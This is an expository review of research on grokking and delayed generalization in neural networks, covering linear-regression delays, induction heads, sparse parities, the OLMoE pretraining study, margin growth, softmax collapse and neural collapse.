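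Kumar and colleagues analyzed a task in which the target is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. With d input dimensions, a lazy network, which barely changes its features during training, needs on the order of d² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs only on the order of d. For 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is a million examples versus a thousand. If the number of examples is between these two amounts, a network that starts out lazy first fits the training set without generalizing, then generalizes better once its features align with the unknown direction.

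Multiplying the network's output by a constant controlled the length of the delay. When the constant is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the training set, so the features hardly change at first and the delay is long. Reducing the constant makes the features change immediately, and the delay disappears. The same adjustment removed the delay in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which was trained with weight decay and cross-entropy. This is strong evidence that the speed of feature learning affects grokking even in the case the efficiency theory describes best.

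The two theories partly complement each other. Varma and colleagues explain why the network ends up using the generalizing circuit, but not why it learns that circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. One possible reason is that training starts in the lazy regime. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of that regime. They don't derive the exact training set size or training time at which a network goes from memorizing to grokking.

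Both theories also predict grokking only in a middle range of dataset sizes. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the gap between test and training loss is approximately inversely proportional to the number of examples per input dimension. As this number grows without limit, the equations approach those of single-pass training and the gap disappears.

### A linear model with a delay

Grokking can also occur in models with no hidden features or circuits. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found it in linear regression and calculated the length of the delay. The inputs x are vectors of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The right answer is T · x for some fixed vector T, and the model learns a vector S from n examples. If v = S − T is the model's error, its squared error on an input is (v · x)². Averaging over the training set and over the whole distribution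 gives

training loss = vᵀΣv

population loss = ‖v‖²

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. Over the whole distribution this average is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the population loss.

Gradient descent on the training loss with small steps changes v at the rate

dv/dt = −2ηΣv

The matrix Σ has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. In each of them, the training inputs have a variance ν, the corresponding eigenvalue. The component of v along an eigenvector shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to e^(−2ηνt). If all components start at about the same size, then up to a constant factor

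training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

population loss = average of e^(−4ηνt)

with both averages taken over the d directions. The only difference is the factor ν. A direction in which the training inputs vary little has a small ν, so the model learns it slowly, and the error that remains there adds little to the training loss. It counts in full towards the population loss, because new inputs vary equally in all directions. The training loss can therefore become very small while the population loss is still large.

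The size of this effect depends on the ratio ρ = d/n. For large d and n with n > d, random matrix theory says that the values of ν lie between (1 − √ρ)² and (1 + √ρ)². With many examples per dimension they are all close to 1, and the two losses fall together. When n is only slightly larger than d, the smallest values are close to 0. Late in training, the directions with the smallest ν dominate both losses, so

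population loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √ρ)²

Both losses then shrink roughly exponentially at the rate 4η(1 − √ρ)². The population loss reaches any given low value later than the training loss, and dividing the logarithm of the ratio between them by this rate gives the delay:

Δt ≈ −ln(1 − √ρ) / (2η(1 − √ρ)²)

For 1,000 input dimensions and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives the following delays. Each step uses the whole training set, so one step is one epoch.

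| Training examples | ρ | Smallest ν | Delay (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 720 |
| 1,111 | 0.9 | 0.0026 | 56,000 |
| 1,010 | 0.99 | 0.000025 | 10.5 million |

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold, and the formula holds for very strict thresholds. Looser thresholds give shorter delays. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the training inputs don't vary in some directions. Without weight decay, the model never learns these directions, however many epochs it trains. With fresh examples at every step, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix, so the model learns all directions at the same rate and the delay disappears.

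This matches the experiments of Power and colleagues, where delays became very long as the training set approached the minimum size for generalization. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They produced it on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions that contained irrelevant information. In the linear model, extra dimensions raise ρ and lengthen the delay, although Miller and colleagues worked with different tasks.

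In the linear model, the vector S approaches T smoothly from the first step, and accuracy jumps only because the errors on new inputs fall below the chosen threshold. The model doesn't change from memorizing to understanding, which is how people often describe grokking. Because the jump depends on the threshold, Levi and colleagues call late generalization in this model an artifact of the accuracy measure. The sudden jump is an artifact, but generalization does lag behind training. At ρ = 0.9, the population loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss, and this ratio doesn't depend on the threshold.

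The linear model also leaves out some behavior of transformers. Its population loss never rises, whereas the test loss in Power and colleagues' experiments rose for tens of thousands of steps. The model also has no counterpart to the rotation algorithm, which replaced a different way of answering the training sums. Levi and colleagues say that their model is not a general theory of grokking. It does show that a delayed jump in test accuracy is not, on its own, evidence that a network has changed its method. For the addition network, the evidence of a change in method comes from the analysis of its weights and from the restricted and excluded losses.

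### The same tasks with fresh data

Under all these explanations, the delay should disappear if the training examples never recur. Nanda and colleagues tested this on three further tasks. For each task, they trained some networks on a small closed dataset and others on new random examples at every step.

The first task was adding two five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so a network trained on random pairs almost never sees the same one twice. With fresh pairs, the training and test losses coincided throughout, but with only 700 examples, the network fitted the training set first and generalized later (grokking). In the second task, the network read a random sequence of symbols in which one stretch occurred twice, and had to predict the symbols of the repeated stretch. In the third, it read a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19, exactly one of which was 10 or higher, and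 had to output that number. On both of these tasks, it grokked with 512 examples and showed no gap between training and test loss with fresh ones.

The absence of a gap with fresh data is not surprising in itself, since the training curve is then also a test curve. The comparison is informative because the same network with the same weight decay learned the task in both conditions, and the delay appeared only on the closed dataset. This rules out the task, the architecture and weight decay as sufficient causes of the delay. (The loss still fell abruptly with fresh data, so sudden improvement doesn't depend on repetition in the way the delay does.)

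The experiment doesn't separate the number of examples from the number of passes, since a run of fixed length on 700 examples has both a small U and a large R. The two are hard to separate for grokking because a single pass over 700 examples ends long before a network could show a delay of thousands of steps. Their effects still differ. Once the number of passes is large, adding more examples shortens the delay and eventually removes it.

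### Heavy repetition without generalization

A closed dataset and many epochs don't guarantee that a network will generalize. Power and colleagues trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 and saw no generalization within their step limit, even with 95% of the table as training data. Nanda and colleagues' networks also memorized the training data without going on to generalize when trained without regularization, or on 5% to 10% of the sums modulo 401.

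Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report a failure to generalize that lasted through much longer training. They trained transformers of different sizes on 196 single-digit addition and subtraction expressions, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7. Their largest model, with 10.6 million parameters, answered the training expressions correctly but failed on all four missing ones. They then extended its training to 1.5 million steps. By their count each batch covered half the dataset, so this was about 750,000 epochs, almost 20 times as many as in the addition study by Nanda and colleagues. The model still gave no correct answer to the missing expressions in 40 attempts.

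Barron and White conclude that memorization can be a stable end state for large models. The run shows that hundreds of thousands of epochs are not sufficient for grokking, but it is weak evidence about model size because it was a single run, and the 40 attempts were ten tries at each of four expressions. The learning rate was one millionth, a thousandth of the rate Nanda and colleagues used. With the model's weight decay of 0.1, a weight with zero gradient would have shrunk by only about 14% over the whole run. The efficiency theory predicts grokking only if weight decay has time to act, and in this run it had little effect. The 196 examples may also have been below the critical size for the task.

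Barron and White's smallest model had only 1,460 parameters and was trained without weight decay, and it correctly answered the expressions missing from its training set. They attribute this to the model being too small to store the training set. But when they tested it on numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions and about 5% of the new subtractions right, so it had not learned addition in any general sense.

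A single run is weak evidence of when grokking occurs. Varma and colleagues found that, near the critical dataset size, networks trained in the same way could memorize, generalize or do some of both, depending on their random starting weights. In very small transformers, even rounding differences between processors can determine whether a particular run groks. It is more reliable to train from many random starting weights, with the number of examples, weight decay and training length held fixed, and measure the share of runs that generalize.

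## Abrupt and delayed learning in single-pass training

In grokking, test performance lags behind training performance for a long time, then suddenly catches up. Single-pass training can't produce this lag, but sudden improvements still occur in small networks trained on freshly generated examples and in language models during pretraining. Some researchers have also reported grokking in pretraining, but only after changing its definition.

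### Sudden drops on fresh data

When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on fresh five-digit addition problems, the loss fell in steps. The network writes its answer as six tokens, one per digit, and the loss on each token dropped sharply at a different time. The drop began around training step 150 for the first token and around step 270 for the second. These two drops overlapped, so the second doesn't appear separately in the average loss. A loss averaged over several abilities can therefore look smoother than the loss on any one of them.

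Their other two tasks each produced a single sharp drop with fresh data. When the task was to pick out the only number above 9, the network learned all ten possible cases together. In the task with a repeated stretch of symbols, the drop came when the network formed an *induction head*, a mechanism that also forms in large language models.

An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Ada Lovelace" has occurred before and the current token is "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The mechanism requires two heads in successive layers. The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds a record of the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" also records "Ada". The induction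 head, in the later layer, finds the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

### Parts that work only together

Neither head is useful alone in the repeated-stretch task. The symbols are random apart from the repetition, so the previous symbol gives no information about the next one. The later head cannot find a match until the earlier head supplies the records. At the start of training, improving either head therefore barely changes the loss, so the gradient on each is close to zero. Once both work a little, every improvement in one makes the other more useful, so both gradients grow and the loss falls faster and faster until the mechanism is complete.

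That explains the plateau and the speed of the drop, but not how the process starts. Nanda and colleagues discuss an analogy with the evolution of the eye, in which a light-sensitive membrane was useful before there was a lens. In natural text, one part of the mechanism may likewise be useful before the rest forms, but this can't be the whole explanation here, because a previous-token head has no use of its own in this task. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that the weights reach a half-working pair by random drift, since only a tiny fraction of possible weight settings produce one.

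The explanation Nanda and colleagues find most convincing, though they present it as speculation, is that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of both the previous-token head and the induction head. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one, which would make a rough induction head very slightly useful. The resulting gradient would be weak but consistent, while the gradients for useless combinations would average out to zero.

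### Hidden progress in a parity task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested these ideas on *sparse parities*, a task in which partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. Each input is a list of n numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of k of them, and the network must learn from examples which k matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A network that has identified only two of the three relevant numbers still does no better than chance, because the third reverses the answer half the time.

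The networks received new random examples at every step. Many kinds of network, including ordinary two-layer ones, learned the task with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. In nearly all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

Three observations are evidence against the idea that the networks learn by random search. A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so success should be most common at the start, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples had similar loss curves, so the timing depended little on which examples a run happened to see. The weights also moved steadily during the plateau, in a way that distinguished these networks from ones trained on noise.

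Barak and colleagues then analyzed a simplified network in which the hidden progress can be calculated. They divided the inputs into k groups, each with exactly one relevant number. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. For k = 3 its output is

f = (w₁ · x₁)(w₂ · x₂)(w₃ · x₃)

where x₁ holds the inputs in the first group and w₁ their weights. The loss is −yf, where y is the right answer, so training favours outputs with the right sign. All weights start at 1.

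Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. The gradient on each relevant weight is, up to its sign, the product of the other two relevant weights. All three start equal and so stay equal, and their common value u grows at the rate

du/dt = u²

which gives u = 1/(1 − t). Growth from 1 to u therefore takes a time of 1 − 1/u.

The error depends on how u compares with the noise from the irrelevant inputs. With 10,000 inputs per group, the other 9,999 each contribute +1 or −1, and their sum typically has a size of about 100. Let p be the probability that a group's sum has the same sign as its relevant input, which is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable lies below u/100. The output has the wrong sign when one or three of the groups have the wrong sign, so

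error = ½(1 − (2p − 1)³)

| Relevant weights (u) | Share of training time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 50.0% |
| 35 | 97% | 49% |
| 100 | 99% | 34% |
| 271 | 99.6% | 1% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold during the first 90% of training without visibly affecting the error. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that, for k of at least 3, the share of training time that passes before the error falls to 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

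The calculation uses the gradient of the population loss and involves no training set, so the plateau can occur without memorization or a train-test gap. The plateau arises from the product in the gradient, which makes each relevant weight grow slowly while the others are small. Barak and colleagues also proved that this network learns the task from fresh batches of any size with a suitable learning-rate schedule.

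A plateau isn't inevitable even on this task, since the error began to fall at once in two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units and a polynomial activation function. The length of the plateau also depends on the starting weights, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a network learns abruptly.

Barak and colleagues saw grokking at intermediate dataset sizes when they reused a limited number of examples and trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues similarly describe grokking as what happens when a task with an abrupt transition is trained on limited data with regularization. On this view, the fixed dataset causes the gap between training and test performance but not the sudden improvement.

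### Induction heads in language models

Language models go through at least one such transition early in pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much context improved their predictions by comparing their loss on the 500th token of a text with their loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well should predict later tokens better.

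In models with more than one layer, this advantage stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss when the logarithm is natural) until the models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the probability a model assigns to the right token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The final advantage was similar across model sizes.

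Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. The change didn't coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay. It also appeared in small models trained on a different dataset.

The models' predictions changed as they would if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared once. They also became worse at predicting the first "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. General improvement in language modelling wouldn't explain why this prediction got worse.

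Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could mix in information about the preceding token, which a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't chain two heads, and they developed neither induction heads nor much of the advantage from context. With the change, one-layer models made the transition, and deeper models made it earlier. This fits the explanation for the plateau, because when one of the two parts is built in, the other is useful from the start.

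The evidence is weaker for large models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of the advantage from context. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots from each of those models' training runs. They acknowledge that the transition may be when a model learns to chain layers in general, which would let several mechanisms appear together.

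The transition is unlikely to need repeated training examples. In the large models it happened about 1% to 2% of the way through training, which is within the first pass over the data unless the run made more than about 50 passes. Repetition within a single text does matter, because an induction head is useful only if names and phrases recur in the same context, but documents seen only once can provide that repetition.

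### Late improvement at copying

The bump from induction heads is unusual because most new abilities affect too few tokens to visibly change the average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only about 0.0003, while scores on an arithmetic test improve greatly. A benchmark score can therefore rise long after the training loss seems to have levelled off, even if the model hasn't memorized anything.

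In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and tested whether they could copy from their input. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to produce that sequence's last six tokens. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this delayed jump to grokking.

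The test inputs are strings of random tokens, unlike natural training text, so the delay is not a gap between seen and unseen examples of the same kind. In reply to reviewers, Lv and colleagues reported that the context score of Olsson and colleagues had settled after about 1.85 billion tokens. This is decent evidence that the models learned to use context in ordinary text long before they could reliably copy random tokens, but not that they had memorized their training data in the meantime.

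The scoring probably makes the surge look sharper than the underlying learning, because an answer counts only if it reproduces the whole ending. If a model gets each of the six tokens right independently with probability 0.5, it reproduces 1.6% of the endings, and with probability 0.9 it reproduces 53%. A steady rise in accuracy per token would therefore look like a late jump, much as the choice of threshold produced a jump in the linear model of grokking.

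When Lv and colleagues varied the batch size, models with batches of 32, 64 and 128 all learned to copy after about 38,000 steps, although the largest batches had by then used four times as many tokens as the smallest. They regard this as another similarity to grokking, citing work in which dataset size did not affect the speed of grokking. But dataset size greatly affected the delay in Power and colleagues' experiments. In the parity calculation, progress depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, and a larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy. The copying result looks more like an abrupt transition of that kind, as does the finding that a higher learning rate made the surge come earlier.

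Regularization helped too. Dropout in the attention layers moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion, and both dropout and weight decay raised the final accuracy. Regularization also promotes grokking, but a benefit from regularization isn't enough to show that grokking occurred, because Vyas and colleagues found that a little weight decay improved a network trained on fresh images.

### The OLMoE study

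Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied OLMoE, a full-sized language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on nearly one pass of data. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Its developers released versions saved during pretraining, and Li and colleagues chose ten at equal intervals.

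They compared training text with benchmark questions in four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. For each area they report using 10,000 samples from the pretraining data and 10,000 from a benchmark. (That figure is hard to reconcile with two of the benchmarks, since HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems and the college chemistry section of MMLU has about 100 test questions.)

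A training sample counts as memorized from step p if, at p and every later checkpoint, its loss is below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value. Li and colleagues set ε separately for each area so that 20% to 25% of the samples would qualify by the end of training. A benchmark question counts as learned from step q if the model answers it correctly at q and gets it wrong at most once after that. Samples with the same p form a training group, and questions with the same q form a test group.

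They then paired training groups with test groups on similar subjects. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then chose the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.

The saved models followed instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each one before running the benchmarks. They trained for three epochs on instruction data using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also removed the 10% of benchmark questions that a detection method rated most likely to be in the training data.

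Li and colleagues plot four pairs of training and benchmark groups, all from mathematics. In each pair, benchmark accuracy jumps after the loss on the training group has levelled off, and the delay is longer for groups whose loss levelled off later. They call this *local grokking* because different groups go through it at different times. Across whole areas, they also found that benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after a certain number of training samples had met the criterion for memorization.

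#### Whether the samples were memorized

The criterion doesn't measure memorization in the usual sense. In a robustness check on the chemistry samples, Li and colleagues used thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0 nats per token. At those losses, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% to 22%. A model that had stored a passage word for word would give most tokens in the passage a probability close to 100%. A stable loss of 1.5 or 2 may simply mean that the text is fairly predictable and the model has stopped improving on it.

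Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can qualify before the model has trained on it. They attribute this to the model combining what it has learned from other text, and note that earlier studies might have called it generalization. This may be common, because if the data are in random order and the loss on a sample hardly depends on whether the model has already trained on it, about half of the samples that qualify midway through a single pass are still unseen.

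Grokking experiments avoid this ambiguity by comparing training examples with unseen examples of the same task. An equivalent test here would compare web pages on mathematics that the model had already trained on with similar pages it had not. In single-pass training, the losses on the two sets are likely to be close throughout. The OLMoE comparison instead uses web pages for training and benchmark problems for testing, so the delay also depends on how long the model takes to get from predicting mathematical text to solving problems, and on the effects of fine-tuning.

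#### How the groups create a delay

Sorting the samples by when they stabilize largely determines the shape of the curves. A training group with step p contains samples whose loss is nearly constant after p, so its average loss must level off there. A test group with step q contains questions that the model answers correctly from q onwards. The model must have answered them incorrectly at the previous checkpoint, or they would belong to an earlier group, so the group's accuracy must jump at q.

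Such a jump would appear even without any learning. If the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions were coin flips at each of ten checkpoints, about 310 questions would by chance be wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the last four. Their average accuracy would jump from 0% to 100%. The study allows one later error, which changes how many questions fall into each group but does not remove the jump.

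OLMoE did improve on the benchmarks, so its results are not just noise of this kind. But the curves don't establish that the improvement followed memorization. The delay is the difference between q and p, and Li and colleagues found in their robustness check that changing ε shifts p, the point at which samples count as memorized. A stricter threshold would therefore shorten the delay. Repeating the analysis with randomly paired groups would show whether the delay depends on a relation between the training text and the questions.

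#### What the routing measures add

Li and colleagues looked for changes inside the model that might explain the late improvement. For each sample, they list the experts that receive the most weight in each layer, adding experts until they account for 70% of that layer's weight. The lists for all layers form the sample's *pathway*. They measure the distance between two pathways as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

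Another measure, pathway consistency, follows one sample from layer to layer. Each expert has a vector that the router uses to decide which tokens to send to it. In each layer, the measure averages the vectors of the experts that the sample uses. It then compares the averages from neighbouring layers.

After samples met the criterion for memorization, the pathways of different samples in the same area became more alike, and individual pathways became smoother. Pathways converged most in the early layers but grew more varied in the last layer. The pathways of mathematics samples and code samples did not steadily converge with each other, which suggests that related texts came to share experts. Changes in how evenly the model used its experts explained little of the pattern.

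The routing results are better evidence than the paired curves, because they show that the model kept reorganizing after the loss on these samples had mostly stopped changing. They don't show a switch from memorizing to generalizing, because they measure which experts a text uses, not what those experts compute. For the addition network, Nanda and colleagues could remove either the rotation algorithm or everything else and measure what the remainder could do.

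The measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, whereas training loss was a poor indicator. But each correlation comes from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun to rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over so few points. The measures may still be useful for monitoring a run, which was one of the study's aims, even if they don't explain why the model improves.

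A theorem in the study connects simpler routing with better generalization. It bounds the error of a one-layer mixture of experts by an expression that includes the *effective dimension*

Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹)

where the matrix H records how similarly the model treats each pair of inputs, λ is the strength of regularization, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Fewer distinct ways of treating inputs give a smaller value and a tighter bound. The proof assumes that the router is fixed and that the experts train in the lazy regime, where features barely change. Neither assumption describes a model whose routing changes during pretraining, so the theorem offers an analogy for the OLMoE results, not a derivation of them.

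Li and colleagues found similar trends when they repeated the routing analysis on a model with 55 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens of OpenWebText. OpenWebText contains roughly 9 billion tokens, so this run made nearly three passes over the data and is a less clear case of single-pass training than OLMoE.

### The dispute over the term

Li and colleagues give several reasons for changing the definition. Language models train on predicting the next token, but people judge them on quite different tasks, so Li and colleagues consider the usual comparison of training and test loss unsuitable. Matching a reference text token by token is also a poor measure of whether an answer is right, because a programming problem, for example, may have many correct solutions. Pretraining data are also varied, and a model may learn some kinds of text long before others, in which case a single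 curve for the whole dataset would hide delays that affect only part of it.

These are good reasons to study benchmark performance separately from loss and by subject, but they don't show that the resulting delay is the same phenomenon as grokking. Nanda and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where training and test loss improve together without first diverging, although they suggest that Power and colleagues used the term more loosely. Recent work on small models, such as *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), still defines grokking by the delay between training and validation accuracy.

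Under that definition, OLMoE hasn't been shown to grok. It didn't fit its training samples near-perfectly, and the study doesn't show that it performed better on them than on unseen samples of the same kind. The remaining claim, about transfer, is that a model can keep improving at solving problems after it has mostly stopped improving at predicting related text. That is plausible and useful to know, but the effect doesn't require memorization or repeated data.

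Later papers have cited the OLMoE result more than they have tested it, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that generalization tends to follow memorization in mixture-of-experts models. Its experiments trained existing language models on invented facts for up to 20 epochs and then fine-tuned them on meaningful questions, so they concern repeated data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that performance under data reuse can fall and then rise again. It likens this to grokking but leaves open whether the two are related.

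The closest follow-up, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026), tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. Pairs whose critical phrase occurred in the stretch of pretraining data under study served as a stand-in for training examples, and the rest as a stand-in for unseen ones. This comparison is better than the OLMoE one because both sets test the same skill in the same format.

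Muckatira and colleagues found delayed generalization in five grammatical phenomena. During the delay, the model's internal feature directions associated with a grammatical concept became better predictors of whether a sentence was acceptable. Muckatira and colleagues call the result an *analogue* of grokking, a more cautious claim than Li and colleagues make.

Even here, the delay may have another cause. Phrases that occur in a given stretch of text are likely to be more common, and to contain more familiar words, than phrases that don't. A model could learn a grammatical rule first for common words and later for rare ones, without memorizing any phrase. Comparing pairs with equally common words would help separate the effect of having seen a phrase from the effect of how easy it is.

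## What happens after the training error reaches zero

A network that trains for many epochs on a closed dataset often eventually classifies every training example correctly. Training after that point is called the *terminal phase*. The weights keep changing in this phase because the cross-entropy loss can still fall after the training error reaches zero. Grokking and neural collapse both happen in this phase. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of an image classifier settle into a simple symmetric arrangement.

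### Why the loss keeps falling

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives answer k the probability

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of answer k and the sum runs over all answers. With two possible answers, the loss depends only on the lead m, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

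The network gets a training example right when the margin m is positive, but the loss on that example is above zero for every finite m. Once every training answer is right, no finite weights minimize the training loss, so without weight decay the weights keep growing.

The lead m grows slowly because the gradient shrinks as m increases. For large m, the loss and its slope are both about e^(−m). If m rises at the rate e^(−m), then after a long time t it is about ln t, and the loss is about 1/t. Each tenfold reduction in the loss takes ten times as many steps and adds only 2.3 to the lead.

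Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which the weights grow. They analyzed linear classifiers on data that such a classifier can separate without error. Multiply each input x by its label, +1 or −1, so that an answer is right when w · x is positive. Under gradient descent, the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

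where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ · x ≥ 1 for every training example, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every dataset. This is the direction with the largest *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

The examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights because each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−w·x). An example with w · x = 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with w · x = 10. After the weights double, it counts about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the nearest examples matter, and the weights turn to move the boundary away from them.

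The margin improves much more slowly than the loss, because its distance from the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training step. Between step 1,000 and step 1 million, the loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, but the margin's distance from its maximum only halves.

The theorem holds for plain gradient descent from any starting weights, but in one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, Adam led to a different direction. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training the last layer on features that no longer change. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, uses the theorem to explain how linear classifiers can generalize when there are more input dimensions than examples. Many directions then fit the training set, and standard bounds guarantee that those with a large margin give good results on new data.

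As in the networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on reused images, growing weights also raise the loss on wrong answers, so test loss can rise while test error falls. In the linear case, the loss on an unseen example that stays on the wrong side of the boundary grows in proportion to ln t. Soudry and colleagues observed both trends in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization:

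| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" recommends using the validation error instead of the loss to decide when to stop training. However, most of the improvement in its experiment came before the training error reached zero. At epoch 400 the network still misclassified about 35 of its 50,000 training images, and the next 3,600 epochs lowered the validation error by only 0.2 percentage points.

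### When the logits outgrow the arithmetic

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which can stop this process. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than 2^(−23), about 0.0000001, to 1 gives exactly 1. With two possible answers, this happens in the softmax once the right answer's logit exceeds the other's by about 17. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, so its loss and the gradient on its logit are both 0.

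Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this failure softmax collapse, which is unrelated to neural collapse. They trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, rounding errors began before the network made any progress on unseen sums. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the rounding errors began. The errors began later with 64-bit numbers, which allow a lead of about 37.

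To check that rounding was the cause, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 for z ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − z) for z < 0

With this change, the network trained on 40% of the table generalized without weight decay, even though its weights kept growing. Rounding may therefore have stopped some runs that appear to have settled permanently on memorization.

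The rounding errors explain why learning stopped, but not why generalization was late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to growth in the scale of the weights. In a network with L layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by a positive constant c multiplies the logits by c^L. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling the weights up lowers the loss without changing any predicted class. The updates to the output layers came to point largely in this direction, with cosine similarity up to 0.9.

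They then removed the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights θ, using

g − (θ · g / θ · θ) θ

in place of g. Networks trained this way generalized without first overfitting. Weight decay counteracts growth along the same direction, which helps explain why it so reliably leads to grokking.

### Neural collapse

The margin theorem applies to fixed features, but training a deep network can also lower the loss by changing its features. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured how the last-layer features of image classifiers change.

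Let h be the feature vector that the last hidden layer produces for a training image. The output layer gives class c the logit w_c · h + b_c. Let μ_c be the average of h over the training images in class c, μ_G the average over all training images, and C the number of classes. Papyan and colleagues found that networks approach four properties together:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Features of the same class converge to one point | average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ → 0 |
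| Centred class means have equal lengths and equal angles | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ becomes the same for every c, and the cosine between any two tends to −1/(C − 1) |
| Output weights line up with the class means | w_c becomes proportional to μ_c − μ_G, with the same factor for every c |
| The network picks the class with the nearest mean | the c with the largest w_c · h + b_c is the c with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ |

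With three classes, the centred means form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. With ten, every pair is about 96 degrees apart, the widest angle that all pairs can have at once. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, rather than 100%, because some images in these datasets have wrong labels. The features kept moving towards collapse well after that point.

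A simplified model explains why features of the same class converge. In the *unconstrained features model*, each training example's feature vector is free to take any value, with a penalty on its length. If the output weights are fixed, the best feature vector for an example of class y minimizes

−ln p_y(h) + ½λ‖h‖²

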